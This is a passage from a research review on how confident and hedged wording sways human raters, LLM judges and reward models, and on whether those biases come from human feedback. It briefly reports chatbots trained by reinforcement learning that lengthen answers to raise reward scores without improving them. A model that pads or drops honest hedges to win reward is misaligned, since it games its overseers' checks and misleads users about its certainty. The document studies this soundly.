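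Evidence from ordinary preference data is less clear. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how closely people's choices in three datasets matched various traits, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. "Makes more confident statements" scored between 0.22 and 0.29 across the datasets, a modest but consistent preference, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored close to zero in two of them. An answer may count as more confident because it has strengtheners or because it lacks hedges, so the confidence score combines a reward for strengtheners with a penalty for hedges. It may also reflect quality, because correct answers need less hedging.

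### How tone changes beliefs

Confident wording can affect people who already agree with an answer differently from people who don't. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed a claim, read an AI response, and rated the claim again. Half of the claims were factual and half were opinions. The responses were hedged, plain or emphatic, and either brief or detailed. The detailed ones contained more facts, statistics and sources.

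Detailed responses in plain wording changed beliefs the most. Emphatic responses also moved people toward the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. This fits the results for reliance and liking, where strengtheners added little to a plain statement.

In 19% of all trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, and they did so more often when it hedged. Some had misunderstood which side the AI was on. When the researchers measured movement against the position each participant thought the AI held, the share fell to 12%. A rater may likewise mark down a hedged answer because they found it unclear, which is a fair complaint.

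The experiment can't show whether confident wording hides mistakes, because the AI's answers to the factual questions were always correct and people were right to believe them more.

### When hedges help people who dislike them

Little research has examined how assertive and hedged wording affects people. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies of how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants. A larger experiment shows that people can benefit most from the wording they like least.

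Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right half the time, and everyone could search the internet. For some participants, half the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like…".

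| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to act on the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

People who saw unhedged answers did worse than people who had no AI. First-person hedges removed most of that loss, mainly because participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Those hedges also lowered participants' confidence in the AI and their willingness to use it. If preference labels follow those attitudes, training a model on the labels would remove the wording that made people more accurate. The differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges were small enough to be due to chance.

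The researchers placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong. Participants who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on the unhedged answers (74%) as on the hedged ones (76%). The hedges therefore seem to have made people more careful in general, and several participants said the hedges had prompted them to follow links or search for themselves.

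Well-placed hedges can help people decide which answers to check. In the version of the trivia game where weakeners marked all the wrong answers and no others, participants learned to look up nearly all of the marked answers and rely on the rest. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that expressions of uncertainty should help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, not simply raise or lower their trust.

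Other ways of showing uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that marked uncertainty at different levels of detail, without changing the wording of the answer. Marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them spot its errors. The marks may have made the unmarked words look more reliable than they were.

### Do people ever reward hedging?

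*PRISM-X* (2026) sorted users' stated preferences into groups, one of which was for an AI that is consistent and clearly admits when it is uncertain. But people may not act on this preference when they compare real answers, where the hedged one can seem less useful.

The clearest evidence that hedging can improve ratings comes from research on human speakers. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research. When the scientist behind a study acknowledged its limitations, students rated the scientist as more trustworthy and no less expert. Those hedges gave a reason for doubt, such as a small sample, whereas "I'm not sure, but" conveys only that the speaker is unsure. An AI answer that explained its doubt might also get higher ratings, but the experiment didn't test AI answers.

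People don't reliably reward even human sources for disclosing uncertainty. A science-news experiment summarized in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that disclosing it had no overall effect.

Tone can also go largely unnoticed. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 examples of medical advice from a chatbot. Participants generally rated the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative, and tone made little difference to whether they would follow the advice. Accuracy mattered much more, with inaccurate advice scoring about 2 points lower for trust on a 7-point scale. However, the examples did not vary tone and accuracy independently, and everyone saw them in the same order. The tentative wording may also have been too mild for participants to notice alongside the medical content.

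The advice concerned familiar problems such as heartburn and fever, so many participants could judge it from their own knowledge. In the trivia game, participants had almost nothing to go on except the wording. Tone probably sways raters most when they can't judge the content, which is also when an honest hedge would help them most.

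## How assertive and hedged wording affects AI judges and reward models

AI judges and reward models usually rate an answer lower when it hedges, even if it is correct. Judges also tend to mark down strengtheners such as "I am certain", but only slightly, so they typically rate plain answers highest and hedged answers lowest. The penalty for hedging a correct answer ranges from a point or two to nearly 50 percentage points, depending on the evaluator and the task.

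### Judging one answer against a reference

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* introduces EMBER, a benchmark that includes plain, strengthened and hedged versions of 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and outputs only "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the chatbot's answer is correct. Because the judge has the reference, the answer's tone should not affect the verdict.

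The table shows the share of GPT-4's 844 correct answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged | Change when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | −47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | −19.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | −5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | −3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | −3.0 |

The GPT-4 Turbo row differs from the paper's main table, which shows a gain of 2.0 points on correct answers when they were hedged. The researchers concluded from that table that GPT-4 Turbo favors answers with strengtheners or weakeners. But in their separate results for the two sets of questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on correct answers fell in both, from 84.5% to 81.0% and from 98.0% to 95.1%, or 3.2 points overall. This judge's results for correct and wrong answers seem to have been swapped in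 the main table, so the gain of 2.0 points applies to wrong answers. So does the finding that strengtheners changed 3.8% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts without changing its accuracy.

Hedging also made the judges reject more wrong answers. Llama 3 8B rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. But hedging made the judge stricter about all answers and did little to help it tell correct ones from wrong ones, since its acceptance rate fell by 40 points for wrong answers and 47 points for correct ones.

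About 21% of the weakeners in EMBER are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" or "I don't know", which come close to withholding the answer. A judge that rejected every answer with one of these phrases and ignored all other hedges would lose about 20 points on correct answers, close to GPT-4o's loss. But GPT-4o can't have been rejecting these phrases automatically, because it lost only 6.6 points on New Bing's correct answers, which had the same mix of phrases.

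The researchers found that larger models were generally less sensitive to tone. Llama 3 70B was much steadier than Llama 3 8B, but the more capable GPT-4o lost more than the older GPT-3.5 did on GPT-4's answers.

### Choosing between two answers

EMBER also has 823 instructions, each with one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. For example, one instruction is to convert 5 seconds to milliseconds, and the answers are 5,000 and 500. The judge picks the correct answer without a reference. The table shows each judge's accuracy when both answers are plain, then how many points it gains or loses when the researchers change the wording:

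| Judge | Both plain | Correct answer strengthened | Correct answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | −9.6 | −30.2 | +17.1 | +1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | −6.9 | −19.3 | +13.1 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | −5.2 | −16.5 | +7.1 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | −3.1 | −6.6 | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | −2.4 | −5.0 | +2.9 | −0.2 |

All five judges penalized doubt, and none rewarded certainty. Adding a strengthener to the correct answer made every judge less likely to choose it.

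Hedging both answers nearly cancels the effect on accuracy. A judge should therefore show little bias between two models that hedge equally often, and the most bias when only one hedges. Individual verdicts can still change. When both answers had hedges, Llama 3 8B changed 22% of its verdicts, in roughly equal numbers in each direction.

A judge's result on single answers doesn't predict its result on pairs. GPT-4o lost 19 points when it judged single answers from GPT-4 but only 5 when it chose between two answers. Llama 3 70B lost 3 points on single answers and 16.5 on pairs.

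The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. The researchers had Llama 3 70B judge pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Both answers in a pair could be right, or neither. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time when neither model's answers had hedges or strengtheners, and 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. On the Arena's rating scale, that would take GPT-4o from about 60 points ahead of GPT-3.5 to about 210 points behind it.

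This drop of 36 points is more than twice as large as the same judge's loss on the pairs with one correct answer. One likely reason is that tone has more influence when the two answers are about equally good. The experiment overstates the effect on a model that hedges only occasionally. If GPT-4o hedged a tenth of its answers, and each hedge had the same average effect as in the experiment, its share of wins would fall to about 55%, which would still lower its rating by about 25 points.

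### People with the same reference answers

The researchers had nine people judge 100 of the question-answering items, with a separate group of three for each kind of wording. Accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Each group made 300 judgments, so the 0.3-point difference amounts to one judgment.

These figures combine correct and wrong answers, so the judges' results have to be combined in the same way before we compare them:

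| | Change in accuracy when hedged, all answers |
|---|---|
| People | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | −9.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | −26.2 |

The human figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. It is good evidence that people differ from Llama 3 8B and fairly good evidence that they differ from GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that they differ from the other three judges. The margin doesn't account for differences between individuals, and with only three people per group, one unusually strict person could hide a real effect or create a false one. Hedging may still have had some influence on people, since the three who saw hedged answers agreed less (a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain answers).

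This result is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters missed more errors in assertive answers, because EMBER's raters had the reference answer. When the question was who wrote the song "It's Gonna Take a Lot of Love", the screen showed "Neil Young" as the correct answer. A rater only had to look for that name in the chatbot's reply, whether or not the reply began with "I am confident that". Hosking and colleagues' raters had to find the errors themselves, and players of the trivia game could judge only by the wording.

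GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B penalized hedges heavily even though they, like the human raters, had the reference answer. People showed almost no such bias on this task. The researchers didn't give people the instruction-following pairs, because judging those depends on what each person happens to know. But tone would be most likely to sway people when they have to rely on their own knowledge.

### Newer tests and different prompts

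All five judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still cite EMBER as evidence about judges in general. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), for example, does so in a review of judge biases. The size of the bias depends on the prompt, as it does for length bias.

The EMBER researchers tried two other prompts with Llama 3 70B. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other warned that expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving". The table shows the points lost when the correct answer was hedged:

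| Prompt | Single answers from GPT-4 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 13.6 | 7.7 |
| Warning about tone | 4.3 | 14.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning halved the loss on pairs but more than quadrupled it on single answers. The warning made little difference to either.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also found large differences between prompts. The researchers reworded one of the candidate answers to sound more confident and measured the change in the probability that judges would favor it. Under the baseline prompt, that probability rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the judge. It rose by at most 2 points under one alternative prompt and by 8 to 14 under another. The researchers attribute the larger shift to judges giving an assertive answer too much credit for qualities such as fluency and authority.

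This seems to conflict with EMBER, where strengtheners made an answer less likely to win, but the two experiments change different things. EMBER inserts a phrase such as "confidence level: high", which can sound odd in an answer. Rewording an answer to be more assertive can also remove its hedges, in which case part of the gain comes from avoiding the penalty for expressing doubt.

### Reward models

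Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". People in their trivia game had responded to the same kind of openings, also without seeing a reference answer:

| Opening | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
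| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% |

People and the reward model both ranked weakeners last. They differed mainly on strengtheners, which people treated almost the same as plain statements but the reward model scored 3.21 points lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap predicts that raters will choose the plain opening 96% of the time. In the datasets behind this reward model, plain text apparently beat strengthened text only 54% or 55% of the time.

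The scores probably overstate the effect on ordinary answers, because a reply that stops at "I think it's" isn't an answer. The training data probably includes few such replies, so the model's scores for them may be erratic. The comparison with people is also inexact, since relying on a reply is different from preferring it.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same complete answer that differed only in a confidence score at the end. The questions came from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better ("chosen") answer with a worse ("rejected") one. The researchers added "Confidence:" and a random number from 7 to 10 to one copy, and a number from 0 to 3 to the other. They told the reward model in a prompt that the number was a confidence rating out of 10.

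The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence number, even for the rejected answers, where low confidence would be more appropriate. When the researchers put the high number on the rejected answer and the low number on the chosen one, the models picked the rejected answer much more often than they had without numbers. The preference for high numbers weakened, but did not disappear, when the researchers removed the prompt about confidence.

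Because the experiment compares high confidence with low confidence, it can't separate the reward for certainty from the penalty for doubt.

### The ideal order of hedged and plain answers

To decide which of these preferences are errors, we need a standard for how an evaluator should treat a hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose one. They write r for the reward score, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect answer and U for an added expression of uncertainty:

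r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

If hard-boiled eggs keep for up to one week, this standard ranks four possible answers as follows:

1. "They keep for up to one week."
2. "I'm not sure, but I think they keep for up to one week."
3. "I'm not sure, but I think they keep for up to three weeks."
4. "They keep for up to three weeks."

The plain correct answer ranks first because it gives the reader the fact without a needless reason to doubt it. Both correct answers rank above both wrong ones, since three weeks is unsafe however cautiously the answer is worded. Of the two wrong answers, the hedged one is better because it may prompt the reader to check.

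To produce this order, an evaluator must score plain wording higher when the answer is right and hedged wording higher when it is wrong. A fixed preference for or against hedges can't do this. The evaluator must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so Fein and colleagues apply the standard only to reward models that are capable at the task.

A grading rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks wrong answers the same way. On a scale of 1 to 5, an entirely wrong answer gets 1 if it is confident and 2 if it is unconfident, while "I don't know" gets 3. The rubric treats an answer that expresses no uncertainty as confident, much as the players of the trivia game did.

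EMBER needs a different standard because its judges decide only whether an answer is correct, and a hedge should not change that verdict. A judge that scores the hedged egg answer slightly lower for quality is following the ideal order, but one that calls it incorrect is making a mistake.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and compared the scores. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table gives the result for each model, and the last two columns are simple averages over the four sets:

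| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 40% | 34% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 53% | 13% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 28% | 5% |

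Under the ideal order, the last two columns would both be 100%. Three of the five models chose a plain wrong answer over a hedged correct one more than half the time, and all five usually preferred a wrong answer without the warning to one with it. Skywork Llama 8B led a major reward-model benchmark at the time, so good overall performance doesn't prevent the problem.

The DeBERTa model, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, had the smallest penalty. But even without hedges it picked the correct answer only about half of the time, so its accuracy could not fall much further. Its preference for plain wording was much less lopsided than its scores for bare openings suggested. On questions where it could identify the correct answer, it preferred the plain version of that answer to the hedged one 64% to 79% of the time, depending on the question set.

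If a reward model scores a wrong answer above the correct one, it has in effect rated the correct answer as wrong, so to be consistent it should score the hedged version of that answer above the plain version. Most of the models did not do this. On the mathematics questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain version higher essentially every time, whether or not it could identify the correct answer. AllenAI's model was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the plain version higher 85% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and only 24% of the time when it couldn't.

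Some reward models handled explicit confidence labels better. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether a model preferred higher labels on the questions it could answer. The correlation was close to zero for DeBERTa and highest, at 0.35, for Skywork Llama 8B. But Skywork Llama 8B also had the second-largest penalty for a hedging phrase, so a test with labels can't replace a test with ordinary wording.

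### When marking down a hedge is right

An evaluator that doesn't know the answer can reasonably treat a hedge as a clue. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of errors and overconfidence in language models, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2% of the time. Suppose a judge has to choose between a hedged and an unhedged answer from such models, and knows only that exactly one is right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the unhedged answer is the right one is:

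(0.598 × 0.640) / (0.598 × 0.640 + 0.402 × 0.360) ≈ 0.73

If hedged answers are more often wrong, choosing the unhedged answer is good judgment. An evaluator could learn this preference from natural answers and still look biased in an experiment where researchers add hedges to right and wrong answers alike. This is a fair objection to the tests, but it doesn't justify the largest penalties for hedging. EMBER's judges had the reference answer for the factual questions, and most of Fein and colleagues' reward models could usually pick the correct answer until it was hedged. In both cases, the evaluators should have given this better evidence more weight than the hedging.

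Hedging is also a weak clue to whether an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a judge that relied on hedges would miss most errors. Tone separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models also rarely said what they were unsure about. When a question left out necessary context, only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap.

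Using a hedge to choose between finished answers is different from rewarding a model in training for not hedging. If the models in *Wrong with Confidence* simply stopped hedging, about 44% of their answers would still be wrong, and readers would lose the warning on the hedged answers, which were wrong 64% of the time.

The value of a hedge also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a training reward that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, which the researchers suggest for homework help, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 100, which they suggest for medical diagnosis,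 it should answer when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

The same reasoning applies to a hedged answer, which falls between answering plainly and declining to answer. Suppose λ is 1, and a hedge reduces the value of a correct answer by a tenth but halves the penalty for a wrong one, because some readers will check it. For a system that is right 60% of the time, a plain answer is worth 0.20 on average, a hedged answer 0.34 and "I don't know" nothing, so an evaluator that marks down the hedge favors the less useful answer. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the plain answer is worth 0.90 and the hedged one 0.83, so the evaluator should mark the hedge down.

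## Whether the judges' biases come from human feedback

Human feedback accounts for some of the length bias in reward models, but there is little evidence that it is the main source of the biases in AI judges. The strongest evidence that models inherit bias from people comes from a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes, which favored longer answers. When researchers removed that preference from the votes, the model's scores stopped rising with length. However, language models weigh the qualities of an answer in much the same way before and after alignment training, the stage at which developers use human feedback, and this is the strongest evidence against inheritance.

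A claim of inheritance has three parts:

- The human labels lean in the direction of the bias.
- The bias appears or grows when a model trains on those labels.
- The bias weakens when the labels change and the rest of the training stays the same.

### Do the labels lean that way?

In WebGPT, raters chose the longer answer in about 56% of comparisons. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, hedged text lost slightly more often than plain text. Human labels can therefore carry both biases, though both were small in these cases.

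Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for similar biases in the Skywork collection, the training data for the four reward models in their study. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labeled as preferred 54.4% of the time.

They also calculated how five features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness) correlated with choices on their rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, and suggest that standard training magnifies small patterns in the data. But the correlations have opposite signs. On average, people tended to reject the version with more of the feature and the reward model tended to choose it,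 so the model wasn't magnifying a preference that people had.

The averages combine features that behave differently. People and reward models both favored lists, but people chose the padded version in only about a third of pairs, while reward models chose it in about 60%. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. If so, the training labels didn't favor length either, and the reward models' preference for padding probably has another source.

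Most of these labels weren't human in the first place, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call them that. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where each part of the collection came from:

| Part of the collection | Pairs | Share | Listed source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, a reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
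| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human raters |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Human raters |

The four reward models trained on a later version with about 5,000 fewer Magpie pairs, which barely changes the shares.

The "human" entry for WildGuardMix is doubtful. According to *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, GPT-4 labeled the training examples for harmful requests and refusals, and people checked only 500 of them. Liu and colleagues then turned those labels into preferences without anyone comparing the two answers. Their rule ranks a refusal above a helpful answer if the request is harmful and below it if the request is harmless. HelpSteer2 is therefore the only part where it is clear that people rated the answers, so a random sample of 2,500 pairs would include roughly 230 human labels.

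Any bias the Skywork reward models inherited from their labels came mostly from another reward model. The OffsetBias pairs make it less certain that they inherited one at all, because those pairs are meant to counter biases such as the preference for longer answers. Liu and colleagues also built their two reward models from versions of Llama and Gemma that had already gone through alignment training, so the preference for padding may have existed before training on the Skywork labels.

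Other datasets besides Skywork use AI labels. Liu and colleagues describe another widely used collection, of about 700,000 pairs, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels. Tracing a bias to human feedback therefore requires checking whether humans labeled the data.

### How reward models come to favor length

Singhal and colleagues trained their own reward models, so they could compare the labels with what the models learned. They used three datasets, WebGPT (labeled by raters), Stack (labeled by upvotes) and RLCD (labeled without raters). They then used each reward model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning.

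| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer matches the label | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model matches the label | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chatbot's average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Chatbot's average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

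To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The higher figure for Stack may partly reflect a length limit, since the chatbot's answers were already close to that limit before training.

The reinforcement learning algorithm might have caused the extra length. To check, Singhal and colleagues kept the same reward models and changed the algorithm in several ways, such as penalizing length, discarding very long answers and limiting how far the chatbot could move from its starting point. Some of these runs failed to improve the reward. In the others, the chatbot's answers were often shorter than under standard training but always longer than before training. The researchers therefore traced the problem mainly to the reward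 models.

They also tried doing without a reward model. In its place they used a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has the target length L, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Chatbots trained on this reward beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, respectively, while chatbots trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. What the real reward models had learned besides length therefore added almost nothing to the win rates.

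AI judges decided the comparisons, and they may favor length too, but that can't fully explain the result. Rewarding length can apparently also make answers better. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the chatbot trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The length formula also worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD without the limit on how far the chatbot could move from its starting point. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the limit prevented repetitive filler, so the chatbot had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

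The correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT is not directly comparable with the 55.7% lean in the labels, because a correlation measures how closely scores follow length, not how much length changes them. The WebGPT reward model matched only 6 percentage points more labels than the rule "choose the longer answer". When a model has learned little besides length, its scores can follow length closely even if length changes them only slightly.

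The course of training supports this explanation. On most pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. Their most confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, including most of the wrong ones. Length is easy to learn, and a model that has trouble learning what makes an answer good can rely on length instead.

### How noisy votes become a fixed rule

An evaluator can choose longer answers far more often than its raters did without giving length more weight than they do. Suppose again that raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time, this time between equally good answers. A reward model that learns their preference exactly scores the longer answer ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher. The raters' choices vary, but an evaluator that always picks the higher-scoring answer chooses the longer one in every such pair.

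Combining votes has a much smaller effect. If three raters decide independently, their majority chooses the longer answer in 57.5% of pairs (0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45). Even a majority of 101 raters would choose it only about 84% of the time.

In practice answers also differ in quality, which weakens the effect. Suppose the differences in quality follow a normal distribution centered on zero, have nothing to do with length, and are fully visible to both raters and evaluator:

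| Standard deviation of the quality difference, in score points | Raters choose the longer answer | Evaluator chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal quality) | 55% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 79% |
| 1 | 54% | 58% |

The same evaluator therefore looks extremely biased on pairs of equal quality but only slightly more biased than people on ordinary pairs. Researchers make padded pairs as equal in quality as possible, so a large skew on them is weak evidence that an evaluator favors longer answers more than human raters do. The same caution applies to *PRIMEAPE*, where most of the twelve judges favored longer answers more than the human labelers did on most criteria.

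An experimenter can check a reward model for this effect by averaging the probabilities that its scores imply instead of counting wins. In the example with equal quality, each score gap implies a 55% chance that a rater prefers the longer answer, so the average is 55% even though the longer answer gets the higher score every time. If the average were 70%, the model would value length more than the raters do.

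The way developers build datasets can also strengthen a preference. For each Magpie question, ArmoRM scored five answers, and the highest-scoring answer became "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". A small advantage for length in ArmoRM's scores could therefore decide which answer was labeled "chosen", and the labels don't show how close the scores were.

However, this mechanism can't reverse a preference. If raters choose padded answers only a third of the time, a model that learns their preference and always picks the higher-scoring answer should almost never choose padding. The mechanism therefore can't explain reward models that choose padding 60% of the time.

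### How models write before and after RLHF

For tone, Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. They prompted GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to answer multiple-choice questions and express how certain they were. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the models trained with RLHF did the reverse. A version of GPT-3 trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, still resembled the base model. This suggests the wording changed during RLHF.

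Zhou and colleagues plausibly attribute the change to raters' dislike of uncertainty. But they tested OpenAssistant's reward model, which was not used to train the GPT-3 or Llama 2 models whose wording they compared, and they counted labels from the public datasets used to train that reward model. They showed that each step can happen, but they did not trace one bias from the labels into a finished model.

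The comparison also concerns how models write, not how they judge. A model could learn to leave "I'm not sure, but" out of its own answers without learning to give lower scores to answers that include it. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with Command has the same limitation. To learn whether human feedback changes how a model judges, researchers have to test the same model as a judge before and after the training.

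### How models judge before and after alignment

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made that comparison on a large scale in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, and their results are the strongest evidence against inheritance. They collected the choices of 32 language models on about 5,200 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. Ten of the models were base models. The others had gone through alignment training, such as supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on ranked pairs of answers.

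The researchers compared the two answers in each pair on 29 properties, including length, clarity, friendliness, factual errors and whether the answer admitted its limits. They then fitted a regression for the users and for each model, with separate weights for each type of request:

P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a property, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are about equal. For the three error properties, +1 means A has fewer errors. Each α measures how much the property matters to that judge. For example, if the α for length is 0.20, an answer that is longer than the other but otherwise equal has a 55% chance of winning.

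Li and colleagues correlated the 29 weights of each base model with those of its aligned versions to see what alignment changed. The average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.96 for nine of the ten base models. The exception was Llama 2 7B, at 0.52, which had no consistent preferences for the regression to measure. A model's size predicted its preferences better than its family did.

Alignment made the models more decisive but left the direction of their preferences largely the same. Li and colleagues measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts, "A" and "B", and found that alignment widened it for all ten base models. For Llama 2 70B, the average gap grew from 0.68 to 4.06, equivalent to odds of about 2 to 1 before alignment and about 58 to 1 after.

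This doesn't rule out inheritance for length or tone. A correlation over 29 weights can stay high even if one of them changes a lot. Much of the similarity may also reflect preferences that nearly all models share, such as avoiding severe errors, since even unrelated models of similar size had correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. Pretraining text also includes many human opinions about what makes a good answer, so a bias already in a base model may still have come from people, though not from feedback labels.

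The study also compared users with GPT-4 Turbo. This table counts how often length was among the three most preferred properties, and admitting limits among the three least preferred, across 16 types of request:

| | Users | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Length among the top three | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Admitting limits among the bottom three | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Length ranked high among users' preferences for advice, coding, general knowledge and conversation. It ranked high among GPT-4 Turbo's only when the user had expressed feelings. This difference suggests that GPT-4 Turbo didn't simply learn users' preferences, but ranks don't show how strong a preference is. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were generally stronger than users', so it could favor length as much as they do and still rank it lower.

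Admitting limits is not quite the same as hedging. Li and colleagues counted statements that the assistant couldn't do something or had made a mistake. Users who rate such an answer lower may be objecting to a refusal. Their dislike of such answers was especially clear for unsafe requests, where refusals are common.

GPT-4 Turbo also annotated every property except length, which the researchers measured by word count. That could make its preferences look more orderly and sensible than they are. For example, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of winning with GPT-4 Turbo and a 63% chance with users, other things being equal. But the errors were identified by GPT-4 Turbo, so its preferences would naturally match its own ratings. When four of the researchers checked 50 pairs, they accepted about 93% of its ratings on the basic properties, including 95% of those for admitting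 limits, but only 85% of the individual errors it reported. They accepted every reported error in only 75 of the 100 responses. This problem affects the length results only indirectly, because the regression holds the other properties constant and those depend on GPT-4 Turbo's ratings.

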